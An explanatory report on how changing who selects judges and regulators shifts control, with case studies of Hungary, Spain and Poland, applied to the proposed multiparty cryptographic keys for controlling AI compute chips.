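# Changing who appoints judges and regulators, and what it means for choosing holders of AI compute keys

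## How judges, regulators and AI keyholders are selected

Constitutional judges, election commissioners and the heads of regulatory agencies usually serve fixed terms, and in most democracies a government may not dismiss them for decisions it dislikes. But it may still be able to change who chooses their successors. Governments in Hungary, Poland and Israel have all tried this since 2010.

Some AI governance researchers propose that the most powerful computer chips should run only when several people or bodies, each with a cryptographic key, approve. This office does not exist yet, but its keyholders would resign, die or reach the end of their terms, as judges and regulators do, and somebody would have to appoint their replacements.

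### An appointment as a chain

Often only a president or monarch signs a judge's formal appointment, but other people have already proposed candidates and voted on them, and someone chose those people too. In this report, the selecting body is the committee, council or assembly that decides who may be appointed, and its members are the selectors, regardless of who signs the appointment.

Albania selects its Constitutional Court judges in several steps. The president, the parliament and the High Court each appoint three judges and their replacements, from candidates selected by a separate Justice Appointments Council. Parliament's appointees need three fifths of the vote, and the constitution provides a fallback if parliament fails to choose among the three candidates, according to *Opinioni i Venecias* (2020) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional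 law. A government that wanted its own people on the court could try to influence either the vote in parliament or the council that selects the candidates.

How much influence each body has over an appointment depends on the detailed rules. The Venice Commission (2022), in a compilation of its opinions on judicial councils, approved of a Moldovan draft that let the president reject a nominee only once, because the council that nominated judges then kept the decisive influence. For Serbia, it recommended that nominators send parliament one name for each vacant seat on the judicial council, so that parliament could reject a candidate but not choose among several.

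Countries differ a good deal in how they select judges. International IDEA's *Judicial Appointments*, a primer for constitution drafters, covers career judiciaries, independent commissions, and appointment by the legislature and executive together. Verfassungsblog (2025) adds the extremes: executives that appoint judges without disclosing how they chose them, and Mexico, which in 2024 adopted popular election even for its Supreme Court.

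Much of Europe uses a judicial council, a standing public body of judges and non-judges with powers over judges' careers and discipline. Membership is mixed because judges might look after their own interests if they alone chose judges, and politicians might choose for loyalty. So the Venice Commission's *Shaping Judicial Councils to Meet Contemporary Challenges* (2022), the conclusions of a round table, repeats a Council of Europe recommendation that at least half the members be judges elected by other judges. Where parliament elects the rest, it should do so by a majority that involves the opposition.

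A government that controls the body selecting a regulator's members can come to choose most of them without removing anyone early. Suppose a broadcasting regulator has nine members who each serve nine years, with one term ending every year. A committee of seven picks the successors by simple majority. The government names three of the seven, and the courts, the universities and the bar name the other four. Parliament then passes a law that gives two of those four seats to the government, which now has five of the seven votes. The regulator's members and powers stay the same that day, but the government now decides who fills every vacancy. Once five terms have ended, it has picked five of the nine members.

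The size of the regulator makes little difference. If terms are evenly spread, new selectors fill a majority of the seats in roughly half the length of a full term, and sooner if members resign or die. If all the terms end together, they can do it in a day. This is one reason why the Venice Commission objected in 2017 to a joint term for the members of Poland's judicial council: members whom different parliaments elected are more likely to differ in their politics. (The arithmetic covers who picks the members. How the members then vote is a separate matter, and appointees do sometimes disappoint the people who chose them.)

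Changing who selects the members of a court or regulator affects only who fills future vacancies. The current members, the number of seats and the body's powers stay the same. A government can also dismiss members before their terms end, but this happens on a known date and the dismissed members can go to court. It can add seats, which creates vacancies immediately, or remove powers, which leaves the members in place with less to decide. A determined government can combine all of these methods. Changing the selectors is the only one that requires waiting for vacancies, and it is the easiest to present as a technical reform.

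### The parts of a selection rule

The composition of a selecting body is the list of its seats and who fills each one. In the invented country, the change in composition alone produced the result, since the committee still decided by simple majority.

The voting threshold is the number of votes a candidate needs. With *n* selectors and a threshold of *k*, the smallest group that can stop a choice by withholding its votes, called the blocking group, has *n − k + 1* members. In a committee of seven, four selectors can block if a candidate needs four votes, three can if a candidate needs five, and one can if the vote must be unanimous. The two outsiders who kept their seats in the invented committee could have stopped the government only if the threshold had been at least six.

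A high threshold can produce opposition consent, meaning that the governing side cannot select anyone without votes from outside it. Whether it does depends on election results as much as on the law. When Serbia proposed that parliament elect some members of its judicial council by a two-thirds vote, the Venice Commission supported the threshold but noted that one party dominated the parliament and could easily reach it. The Commission also recommended eligibility rules to put some distance between the candidates and party politics. Hungary's governing parties won two thirds of the seats in 2010, so they could reach a two-thirds threshold without opposition votes.

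Some rules let a particular group block an appointment. In Bosnia and Herzegovina, where judges and prosecutors share one council, a draft law required a majority of all members, including at least seven judges, to elect a judge. Prosecutors therefore could not fill a judge's post without support from the judges.

When an appointment requires the opposition's consent, the two sides may never agree. A deadlock rule determines what happens to the vacant office in that case, but it can undermine the consent requirement. If the rule lets a smaller majority decide in a later round, the governing side has little reason to bargain in the first, because it can wait. The Venice Commission identified this drawback in an opinion on Montenegro and advised a fallback that neither side wants, so that both prefer a deal. It has suggested proportional voting and, to Bulgaria, letting the president or an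 ombudsman temporarily fill a minimum number of the seats. It acknowledges that there is no single model and that such rules are hard to design.

Appointments outside the courts can deadlock too. The Venice Commission (2025) has compiled its opinions on qualified majorities and deadlock for judges, prosecutors general, ombudspersons and independent bodies. When Georgia changed the rules for its election commission, the Venice Commission listed the new deadlock rule for vacancies among its major concerns and judged that the changes were not enough to secure a process based on consensus.

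The amendment rule sets who may change the composition, the threshold or the deadlock rule, and by what majority. It limits how much protection those other rules can give. If a candidate needs two thirds of parliament but an ordinary law sets that figure, a simple majority can lower the figure first and then elect the candidate. A bill in Luxembourg came close to this arrangement by requiring a two-thirds vote of parliament for two members of the new judicial council. The Venice Commission welcomed the two-thirds requirement but wanted it in the constitution. In 2017, Poland's parliament used an ordinary law to give itself the power to elect the judicial members of Poland's own judicial council, whom judges had previously elected.

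### Compute, keys and signatures

Compute is the processing power used to train AI models on data and to run them afterwards. Training the largest models takes thousands of specialised chips working together in a data centre. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why a government might find chips easier to regulate than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, owners can stop others from using a physical chip, chips and operations can be counted, and very few companies can make the chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were AI chips for data centres, so controls on these chips need not affect phones or laptops. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite the research group Epoch AI's figure of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips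 worldwide.

Digital signatures can make a chip accept instructions only from certain people. Each person has a private key, which is a very large secret number, and a matching public key that anyone may see. A computer calculates a signature from the private key and a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that message and key, but cannot use it to produce a new one. The check fails if even one character of the message changes. A chip that stores the public key can therefore ignore any instruction without a valid signature.

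A *k*-of-*n* signature spreads this power over a group of *n* keyholders, and an instruction is valid once any *k* of them have signed. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a thief with one stolen key cannot authorize an instruction, and the group can still authorize instructions if one key is lost. The formula for blocking groups also applies here, so any three of the five can stop an instruction by refusing to sign.

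Engineers can build such a scheme in two ways. The chip can store a list of *n* public keys and count the valid signatures, so replacing a keyholder means changing the list. Or engineers can split one private key into *n* shares, so that *k* shareholders together produce a single signature without anyone ever assembling the whole key. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this second method, threshold signing, as the basis of existing commercial services that safeguard digital assets for their owners.

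Making a chip's operation depend on a signature is harder. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design that scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a simple but necessary operation. From time to time, each circuit generates a new random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. If no signed licence for that number comes back, the circuit disables the operation it controls and the chip's calculations go wrong. Petrie makes "off" the default because nobody can reliably send a stop signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection.

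### The proposal to share a start switch

Sastry and colleagues gave an early, full account of how several parties could jointly control such a lock. They suggest using digital votes and vetoes to share control over a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. The chips would begin processing only when all the parties had signed the workload. Within one country, the signing parties might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues leave the institutional arrangement open. They call this family of mechanisms "highly speculative" and think this one may be justified only in extreme scenarios.

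The precedent cited for AI compute keys is the permissive action link, a security device on nuclear weapons that requires more than one authorised person to unlock a weapon. It lowers the risk that one person's error or malice ends in catastrophe. It is a fair precedent for the lock but a weaker one for the keyholders, because the people who unlock a country's nuclear weapons answer to a single chain of command and don't need to be independent of the government. A regulator and an auditor who share control of AI training are useful only if different people picked them.

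Sastry and colleagues also warn about their own proposal. Shared control makes it harder for one actor to do something with enormous consequences for everyone else, but it also gives "enormous power" to each party that can refuse. They point to cases where well-meant vetoes blocked progress, including progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. The warning applies most strongly to the version they describe, in which all parties must sign (*k* equals *n*), so any one of them can block a training run. A lower *k* weakens each veto but lets a smaller group approve a dangerous run. Another practical problem is that keyholders must know enough about a run to judge it, while its developer may have good commercial reasons for secrecy.

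Later proposals keep the idea of multiparty control but differ on whose approval is needed. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists multiparty control among the features that an alliance of chip-producing states could require in new chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces a set of rules. Anyone from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states" could have the power to write those rules, which might require several states to approve a large training run.

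Nobody had built such a system by spring 2026. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms and rated multiparty control of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four readiness classes, noting that no prototype exists. Some of the components already exist. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys fused into it at the factory and checks signatures on its own firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, and then four more years before enough chips in use had them.

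Researchers have paid less attention to the institutional side than to the engineering. Ansari's list of open problems includes what to do when a signatory does not respond and how to govern the selection of signatories. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposed international agreements on AI, four of which would require an authority's approval before training, but their comparison covers only technical enforcement, not institutional structure.

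A vacancy among keyholders would do more damage than one on a court, which can usually keep hearing cases with a seat empty. In a 3-of-5 scheme with one vacancy, three of the remaining four keyholders must sign, so two can block a training run instead of the usual three. With two vacancies, every remaining keyholder has a veto. With three, no valid signature is possible and the chips stay off. The pressure to fill vacancies quickly would be strong, and whoever filled three of them could approve or refuse any training run without having removed anyone. This raises the question of who should choose a keyholder's successor.

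## Opposition consent in Hungary and Spain

Constitutions usually try to secure opposition consent by requiring a supermajority, such as three fifths or two thirds of parliament. This works only while no single party or coalition holds that many seats. Hungary's parliament has 199 members, so a two-thirds vote takes 133. A government with 125 seats needs eight opposition votes to appoint a judge, while a government with 133 needs none.

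Hungary used to have a second safeguard for when one side held two thirds of parliament. Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, removed it in 2010, and the government that defeated Orbán in 2026 has chosen six judges of its own without restoring it. The main argument against such safeguards is that an opposition can block appointments indefinitely, and Spain's opposition blocked them for five and a half years.

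### One vote for each parliamentary group

Hungary's Constitutional Court dates from the end of communist rule in 1989. To become a judge, a candidate first needed a nomination from a parliamentary committee. Each parliamentary group, meaning the MPs of one party, had one member on this committee, whatever the group's size. The candidate then needed the votes of two thirds of all MPs. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, points out that the opposition usually had more groups than the government (Magyar Helsinki Bizottság, 2026), so nominations required a deal between the two sides.

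The nominating committee mattered most when the government was strong. From 1994 to 1998, Socialists and liberals governed in coalition with 72 per cent of the seats, enough to elect any judge they liked. But they had only two of the six groups, so they could not nominate a judge without opposition support.

According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the parties ended up having to choose judges in pairs under this rule, which left seats empty for long periods. A pair was easier to agree on than one judge because each side could have its own. The Committee's larger complaint is that parliament controlled both stages, so no other institution or outside expert had a say in who joined the body that was supposed to check parliament.

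### The amendment of 2010

In April 2010 Fidesz and its ally, the Christian Democratic KDNP, won 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, more than the 258 needed for two thirds. The new parliament had five groups: Fidesz, KDNP, the Socialists, the far-right Jobbik and the green party LMP. Under the old rule the governing side would have had two of the nominating committee's five votes, one short of a majority. It had enough seats to elect judges without help, but would have needed another group's vote to nominate them.

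The government amended the constitution that June to give each parliamentary group seats on the nominating committee in proportion to its number of MPs, according to *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary's "One-Party Elected" Constitutional Court Judges* by the Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee. On a committee of nine, that would give Fidesz and KDNP six votes. The amendment ended opposition consent, because the government already had the two-thirds majority needed for the final vote in parliament. It could look like a minor procedural change, because it left the two-thirds requirement in place and proportional seats are the ordinary rule for Hungarian parliamentary committees.

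President László Sólyom, who had been the Constitutional Court's first president, sent the amendment back to parliament. He argued that more institutions should take part in choosing judges, and preferred to divide the appointments among parliament, the head of state and the president of the Supreme Court. Parliament kept its own version, dated 5 July 2010.

The old rule was in the constitution, where the Venice Commission usually wants such rules to be, but this did not protect it because two thirds of a single chamber could amend the constitution. Any government with enough votes to elect judges alone could therefore also abolish the committee that stopped it from nominating them. The 1994 coalition had the votes to abolish the committee but left it in place.

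It is unclear how much the old committee would have prevented after 2010. Fidesz and KDNP needed one more vote, which any of the three opposition groups could have supplied. Jobbik later supported two of the new judges, Béla Pokol and Imre Juhász, so those two might have been nominated anyway. Giving each group one vote also rewards parties for splitting up. Fidesz and KDNP had run on a joint list, but the old rule gave them two votes because they sat as two groups.

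After the amendment, parliament elected István Stumpf in July 2010 and five more judges in June 2011, when the government enlarged the court from 11 seats to 15. By April 2013, less than three years after the change, judges chosen by the governing parties under the new rule held eight of the 15 seats. Three more took office in the autumn of 2014, bringing the total to 11. The three organisations call these "one-party" judges, although Pokol and Juhász also had Jobbik's votes. Judges served nine-year terms at the time of the amendment, so the governing side would probably have waited longer for its majority without the extra seats.

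### Two by-elections and a green party

Fidesz and KDNP won a two-thirds majority again in 2014, with the minimum 133 seats in a parliament that now had 199. They lost one seat in a by-election in February 2015 and another that April, which left them with 131 for the next three years.

In 2016, four seats on Hungary's Constitutional Court needed filling, and the government could no longer fill them without opposition votes. LMP, an opposition party with five MPs, agreed to support Attila Horváth, Ildikó Hörcherné Marosi, Balázs Schanda and Marcel Szabó, and parliament elected all four in November. Earlier that month, a constitutional amendment had received 131 votes and failed by two because no opposition party would support it.

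Nobody had restored the old nominating committee, and Fidesz still dominated the new one. The two-thirds threshold began to require opposition consent again only because two constituencies had changed hands. It stopped doing so in 2018, when Fidesz won back its two-thirds majority. The effect of Hungary's constitutional threshold therefore depended on a couple of seats.

The consent that Fidesz needed in 2016 was also fairly easy to get. It needed two votes and could seek them from whichever opposition party asked for the least in return. It made the deal with LMP, the smallest group in parliament, and the Socialists and Jobbik, which had far more voters, had no part in it. A rule that requires votes from outside the government can therefore be met without the main opposition party.

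Still, LMP's agreement may have affected who joined the court. In a September 2026 overview of the court, the daily Népszava names Schanda and Szabó as the two least partisan of the judges who remain from the Fidesz years. Schanda has regularly written dissenting opinions, and in April 2026 Szabó called on the court's president, Péter Polt, to resign. Both were among the four judges LMP supported. This is one newspaper's view of two people, and nobody knows whom Fidesz would have chosen if it had held 133 seats in parliament.

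By early 2026, all 15 judges had taken office under the 2010 rule. Fidesz and KDNP had chosen 11 of them on their own, the same number as in 2014, though several of the judges were different.

### Tisza keeps the rule

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election of 12 April 2026 with 54 per cent of the votes and 70 per cent of the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that Fidesz won 67.8 per cent of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2022. A two-thirds threshold is meant to be hard to reach, but Hungary's electoral system gives the winner such a large bonus that a little over half of the votes was enough in both elections.

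Tisza used its majority to pass the 17th Amendment to the constitution, which took effect on 19 July 2026. The amendment removed President Tamás Sulyok and reinstated a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) found too few due process safeguards in this plan. The amendment also cut judges' terms from 12 years to nine and let the judges elect their own president again, as they had before 2011. It did not change how judges are nominated. Parliament's standing committee on constitutional affairs nominates them under section 7 of the current Constitutional Court Act (Országgyűlés, *2011. évi CLI. törvény az Alkotmánybíróságról*, 2011). Fidesz gave the committee this task in 2022, replacing a temporary committee, but seats are still allocated by party strength.

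The first vacancy came in July, when the amendment ended the term of Csaba Hende, a former Fidesz MP. Tisza nominated Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, to replace him, and parliament elected Sonnevend only days later, on 27 July. He received 138 votes, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24.

On 1 September four more judges, including Polt, left because of the age limit. Magyar named five candidates on 10 September, four for those seats and one for the seat of Ágnes Czine, whose term ends on 15 November. The nine-member nominating committee heard them on 14 September, and each of Tisza's candidates got eight votes, as Infostart's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) reports. Five candidates proposed by the far-right party Mi Hazánk got one vote each. On 15 September parliament elected Tisza's five by 137 votes to six and swore them in.

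From mid-November, Tisza will have chosen six of the 15 judges. The next scheduled vacancies come in 2028, when the terms of Horváth, Hörcherné Marosi, Schanda and Szabó end. If Tisza still has a two-thirds majority and the rule has not changed, it can choose their successors, which would bring its total to ten. The four departing judges are the only ones whom an opposition party helped to select in the Fidesz years, by withholding or giving votes that the government needed.

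### The arguments over the new judges

The government has mostly defended the people it chose. Magyar said Sonnevend's nomination reflected an aim to fill public offices with honest people who can think independently. He said that in choosing the five September candidates, Tisza had consulted many lawyers, looked for integrity and professional achievement, and wanted every main field of law represented on the court. Népszava found that most commentators outside Fidesz did not doubt the candidates' ability or independence.

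The wider reform, the draft 17th Amendment, was meant to keep constitutional institutions working under the rule of law until Hungary has a new constitution, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's June summary of its preamble (2026). The government said that letting the judges elect their own president would make the court more independent. But parliament still elects the judges by a two-thirds majority, as 24.hu's *Bárki véleményezheti, hogyan válasszák meg Polt Péter utódját* (2026) observed, so political influence remains possible.

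Amnesty International's Hungarian section objected before the July vote, though it did not question Sonnevend's quality. Parliament had 60 days to fill the seat, and Amnesty saw no reason to do it within days, since the deadline was meant to leave time to consult lawyers and other parties. Népszava's *Az Amnesty International bírálja a Tiszát, amiért már hétfőn új alkotmánybírót választana* reports that Amnesty concluded this was one-party selection, the same as before. The law professor Péter Hack made a similar criticism, calling Sonnevend an excellent candidate but seeing no real difference between Tisza's procedure and Fidesz's.

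The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's criticism carries particular weight because the Committee supported removing judges. It would have gone further than Tisza and ended the terms of all the judges whom one party had nominated and elected, after a short transition under a new selection procedure. It holds that a government may break the normal rule against removing judges when a court has lost its independence, but only if it also makes their successors more independent. In an earlier paper, the Committee had warned against refilling such posts under the rules that had caused the decline. By August it was writing that independence would be an illusion if the new judges came through the same political procedure.

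The Hungarian Helsinki Committee proposed that no two-thirds majority should be able to choose constitutional judges alone. Infostart's *Másként választana alkotmánybírákat a Magyar Helsinki Bizottság* (2026) sets out the options. One is to divide the appointments among the head of state, parliament and the full assembly of judges of the Kúria, Hungary's supreme court. The other is to bring back equal representation of parliamentary groups on the nominating committee until there is a new constitution, with an added mechanism against deadlock. The Committee also suggests involving law faculties or the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, holding public hearings, and excluding anyone who has been an MP in the past four years. The current Act already excludes anyone who has been a minister or party leader in that period.

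Dividing the appointments among parliament, the head of state and the Kúria would probably limit a single party's control less than it appears to. Hungary's parliament elects the head of state, so the party that chooses parliament's judges can also choose the person who appoints another share of them. Only the Kúria's share would be outside that party's control from the start.

The old nominating committee would have made much more difference in 2026, but how much depends on whether the main opposition, Fidesz and its small ally KDNP, counts as one parliamentary group or two. If they count as two, as they did in 2010, parliament has four groups. Tisza would then have one vote in four despite holding 70 per cent of the seats, and Fidesz and KDNP could together block every nomination to the Constitutional Court. If they count as one, parliament has three groups, and Tisza could nominate judges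 with the support of Mi Hazánk.

Fidesz did not ask for a vote on the new judges. Its MPs boycotted both elections, arguing that the vacancies were unlawful, and in September they left the chamber before the ballot. According to Origo's *Reformtervek, átalakulás és a Sólyom László által megteremtett joggyakorlat* (2026), János Bóka of Fidesz told parliament that Tisza was abusing its two-thirds majority to occupy the court and that his party would not help. The boycott did not affect the result under the present rule, but under the old one, with KDNP as a separate group, it could have kept all six seats empty.

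The best argument for what Tisza did, though not one Magyar gave, is that Fidesz could have preserved its appointees' majority on the court if it had been able to block successors. After the four judges left on 1 September, ten of the remaining 11 members dated from the Fidesz years. But this argument supports an exception with an end date, or a consent rule with a good way out of deadlock, rather than a rule that lets each new two-thirds majority pick its own judges. The government did provide for failed votes when the judges elect their president. According to Népszava's *Maga választhatná meg elnökét az Alkotmánybíróság, nem pedig az Országgyűlés*, the bill the government published in July allowed up to three further rounds between the two leading candidates, and then a new call for applications.

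### Spain's expired council

Spain shows what can happen when no party is strong enough to escape the consent requirement. Its judicial council, the General Council of the Judiciary, appoints Supreme Court judges and the presidents of the higher courts, and chooses two of the 12 members of the Constitutional Court. The council's 20 members serve five-year terms and elect its president. Under the 1978 constitution, the two chambers of parliament elect eight of the members, all lawyers, by a three-fifths majority. The other 12 are judges, and the constitution leaves their selection to an organic law, which Congress, the lower chamber, can pass with an absolute majority. Since 1985 parliament has also elected these 12 by three fifths.

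In Congress three fifths means 210 of the 350 seats, so 141 deputies can block an appointment. No party has ever won 210. For decades the Socialists and the conservative People's Party reached the threshold by dividing the council's seats between them. They sometimes agreed late, and the council whose term ended in 2006 stayed in office until 2008.

The council that took office in 2013 had a conservative majority, because the People's Party was then in government and had proposed ten of the 20 members. Its term ended in December 2018, six months after the Socialists came to power. The two parties had reached a deal on its successor that November. Then a message leaked in which the People's Party spokesman in the Senate told colleagues that the party would control the Supreme Court's criminal chamber "from behind". Manuel Marchena, the judge both parties wanted as the council's president,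 withdrew, and the deal collapsed.

Under the law, an outgoing council stays in office until parliament elects a new one, so the conservative majority remained. The People's Party began to insist that judges should elect the 12 judicial members in future, and at times made this a condition for renewing the council. The Socialists replied that the constitution required immediate renewal, and that the People's Party had not given judges the choice when it had an absolute majority. Both positions had some merit. European standards do favour election by judges, but the People's Party also gained from each month of delay. After the election of November 2019, it held 89 seats in Congress and the far-right Vox held 52, for a total of 141, exactly the number needed to block a renewal.

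In October 2020 the governing parties proposed letting an absolute majority elect the 12 judicial members if a three-fifths vote failed. Only the organic law protected the selection of these members. European institutions objected that the change would let the government choose a majority of the council, and the governing parties dropped the plan in 2021.

They tried a different kind of pressure in March 2021, with a law that barred an expired council from making senior judicial appointments. The law made keeping the old council less useful to the conservatives, but the People's Party held out for another three years. Perhaps it did so because the deadlock also prevented appointments by a new majority that the Socialists might have influenced.

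Meanwhile, the Supreme Court was losing judges to retirement and death and could not replace them. By mid-2024 about a third of its 79 posts were vacant, and cases took longer. The council's president, Carlos Lesmes, resigned in October 2022 in protest at the deadlock. The dispute also reached the Constitutional Court. Parliament had restored the expired council's power to choose two of that court's members, but the conservatives on the council delayed, and the government tried to lower the council's voting threshold. In December 2022 the Constitutional Court voted six to five to stop the Senate from voting on the change, a step it had never taken before. The council made its two appointments by the end of the month.

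The two parties reached an agreement in Brussels on 25 June 2024, after months of talks mediated by the European Commission. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez had threatened to take away the council's appointment powers if there was no deal by the end of that month. The European elections, which had given both parties a reason not to compromise, had also just passed, so it is hard to tell how much the mediation or the threat contributed. Each party proposed ten of the 20 members. The new council took office in July, more than five and a half years late, a delay longer than a full term.

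An accompanying law required three fifths of the council to approve the most important judicial appointments, so neither group of ten could make them alone. The members took until September to agree on a president, Isabel Perelló. They began to fill the vacancies, but some of the most senior posts remained in dispute into 2025.

The same law required the council to propose a new way of electing its 12 judicial members. In February 2025 it sent parliament two competing models, each supported by half of the council. Judges would elect the members directly under one model, while under the other they would vote but parliament would make the final choice. The deal did not change the election rule or the rule that keeps an expired council in office, so the same dispute could recur when the current term ends in 2029, unless parliament amends the law first.

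When several seats are open at once, parties can meet a consent requirement by dividing them up, as in Spain's deal and Hungary's old habit of choosing judges in pairs. Each side then picks people it trusts, and neither has to accept a compromise candidate. In 1986 Spain's Constitutional Court accepted parliament's right to elect all 20 members but warned that the parties should not simply share out the seats in proportion to their strength. If only one seat is open, the parties have to find a candidate acceptable to both or leave the seat vacant.

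### Who gains from refusing

A party will refuse any deal worth less to it than what the deadlock rule gives it if talks fail. So the useful way to compare deadlock rules is by who gains when talks fail.

**The incumbent stays.** Spain used this rule for its council. The institution keeps working, and nobody can empty it by refusing to vote. But the side that did better in the previous round of appointments keeps its advantage, which is largest just after it loses an election, when the other side most wants new members. Taking powers away from a council whose term has expired, as Spain did in 2021, makes the incumbents less valuable to their own side, but it also harms people waiting for a court decision.

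**The seat stays empty.** A vacancy benefits whichever side has a majority among the remaining members, as Fidesz would have had on Hungary's court in September 2026. It can also benefit a government that wants a weak institution. For example, a government that expects to lose cases has little reason to fill a court's vacancies quickly. Vacancies among AI keyholders make the required signatures harder to collect, so the side that wanted fewer training runs would gain by refusing to agree on a successor, and the other side would have to make the concessions.

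**The threshold falls.** A government that can reach the lower threshold alone gains by waiting. The Venice Commission saw this drawback in Montenegro, and Spain's 2020 proposal shared it. The lower threshold can still require opposition votes, as in Italy, where parliament elects its share of constitutional judges by two thirds in the first three ballots and by three fifths after that. This keeps the consent requirement but does not reliably end a deadlock, and Italy has left such seats empty for more than a year at a time.

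If an outsider fills the seat when the parties cannot agree, neither party can keep it open. But a party that expects the outsider to favor it will refuse to negotiate and wait for the decision. Hungary's president would be a poor choice for this role while one party can elect both the president and the judges. The European Commission was useful in Spain partly because it had no power to choose anyone, but that also meant it could not have ended the deadlock if the parties had kept refusing to agree.

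Of the four, an outsider whose choice neither side can predict gives both sides the best reason to settle. This option neither rewards the incumbents nor lets the government win by waiting. But somebody has to appoint the outsider, and a government with enough votes can change the rule for that appointment too. A deadlock mechanism would not have protected the rule that Fidesz removed in 2010, because the same two-thirds majority could have repealed both.

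The People's Party's demand in Spain suggested another solution, letting judges instead of the parties fill the 12 judicial seats. Poland had a similar rule until 2017.

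## Election by peers in Poland's National Council of the Judiciary

Under election by peers, judges elect the judges who sit on a judicial council. Politicians may fill other seats on the council, but they don't vote on the judges' seats. In a non-binding 2010 recommendation, the Council of Europe's member governments said that judges elected this way should hold at least half the seats and come from every level of the courts.

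Poland used to meet this standard. Its National Council of the Judiciary proposes a candidate for each vacant judicial post, from the district courts up to the Supreme Court, and the country's president makes the appointment. Until 2018, judges elected 15 of the council's 25 members. A law of December 2017 gave the power to elect those 15 to the Sejm, the lower chamber of parliament, where the national-conservative Law and Justice party (PiS) had a majority. PiS lost that majority in 2023, but the new majority has not managed to repeal the law, and in May 2026 it used the law to elect council members.

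### Who fills the 25 seats

Article 187 of the constitution fixes the size of the National Council and the kinds of people who sit on it. The 2017 law changed only who chooses the judges on it. The list of seats in the table comes from ODIHR's *Final Opinion on Draft Amendments to the Act on the National Council* (2017). ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), reviewed an early draft of the change at the National Council's request.

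| Members | Who chose them until 2018 | Who has chosen them since |
|---|---|---|
| 15 judges | Judges | The Sejm |
| 4 Sejm deputies | The Sejm | The Sejm |
| 2 senators | The Senate | The Senate |
| Minister of Justice | Sits by virtue of office | Sits by virtue of office |
| 1 presidential appointee | The president | The president |
| First President of the Supreme Court | Sits by virtue of office | Sits by virtue of office |
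| President of the Supreme Administrative Court | Sits by virtue of office | Sits by virtue of office |

Parliament went from choosing six members to choosing 21. With the justice minister and the Polish president's appointee, the political branches now supplied 23 of the 25 members, up from eight. The other two are the heads of the two highest courts, whom the president also appoints, but from candidates proposed by the judges of those courts. Seventeen of the 25 members were still judges, but the number elected by other judges fell from 15 to zero.

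### How the Sejm elects the judges

PiS had just over half of the Sejm's 460 seats in 2017. Amending the constitution takes a two-thirds majority, so PiS could not change it as Fidesz had done in Hungary. The Polish government's *White Paper on the Reform of the Polish Judiciary* (2018), a reply to criticism from the European Commission, acknowledges this and says the government therefore had to carry out the reform "by different means". An ordinary law needs only a simple majority and the president's signature.

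President Andrzej Duda, although he came from PiS, vetoed a first version of the law in July 2017 and sent parliament his own bill, which required three fifths of the Sejm to elect the judges. If that vote failed, each deputy would have voted for a single candidate, and PiS deputies could have won about eight of the 15 seats, roughly their share of the Sejm. In parliament, PiS accepted the three-fifths vote but replaced Duda's fallback with an absolute majority, which it could reach alone.

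Under the law as passed, a candidate first needs signatures from 25 judges or 2,000 citizens. Politicians and public bodies cannot put anyone forward. Each parliamentary club, meaning the deputies of one party, can then choose up to nine of these candidates. A Sejm committee draws up a list of 15, including at least one candidate chosen by each club that took part. The Sejm votes on the whole list at once, so a deputy cannot accept one judge and reject another. The list passes if it gets three fifths of the votes cast and at least half of all deputies are present. If it fails, the Sejm votes again and an absolute majority is enough.

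The government presented the three-fifths vote and the guaranteed place for each club as protection for the opposition. The guaranteed place does protect it, and PiS benefited from this in 2026. The three-fifths vote does not, because a majority that falls short of three-fifths on the first ballot can hold a second and win without it. The three-fifths threshold can also be low, since it counts only the votes cast. If 230 deputies are present, 138 votes are enough.

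PiS could not fill the list alone because each club could pick at most nine candidates. In March 2018 it supplied nine names, and Kukiz'15, a smaller right-wing party outside the government, supplied the other six. Most of the opposition put nobody forward and refused to vote. As in Hungary in 2016, the governing party needed the cooperation of only one small party. The limit restrains a coalition much less than a single party, because each coalition partner with its own club can pick nine candidates.

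Judges kept a formal role through the signatures, which the government said gave ordinary judges a real chance to influence the National Council's membership. But 25 signatures amounted to only about 0.25% of Poland's 10,114 judges in 2016. A candidate could stand even if almost every other judge opposed them, and the party clubs decided which candidates went forward. Only 18 people stood for the 15 seats in 2018. When the Sejm eventually published the lists of signatures in 2020, they showed that many of the signatories were judges on secondment to the Justice Ministry.

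### What the constitution leaves open

The legal dispute was over who could choose the council's judges. Article 187 requires 15 judges "chosen from amongst the judges" of the various courts but does not specify who chooses them. A later paragraph leaves "the manner of choosing" the members to ordinary law. The government concluded that parliament could name any electorate, including itself.

Critics pointed to the next line of the article, under which the Sejm chooses four members from its deputies and the Senate chooses two from its senators. The drafters named parliament where they wanted it to choose members, and they gave it six seats. It would be odd to fix that number if an ordinary law could raise it to 21. Critics also relied on Article 186, which makes the National Council responsible for protecting the independence of courts and judges. The council is badly placed to protect judges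 from parliament if parliament controls it.

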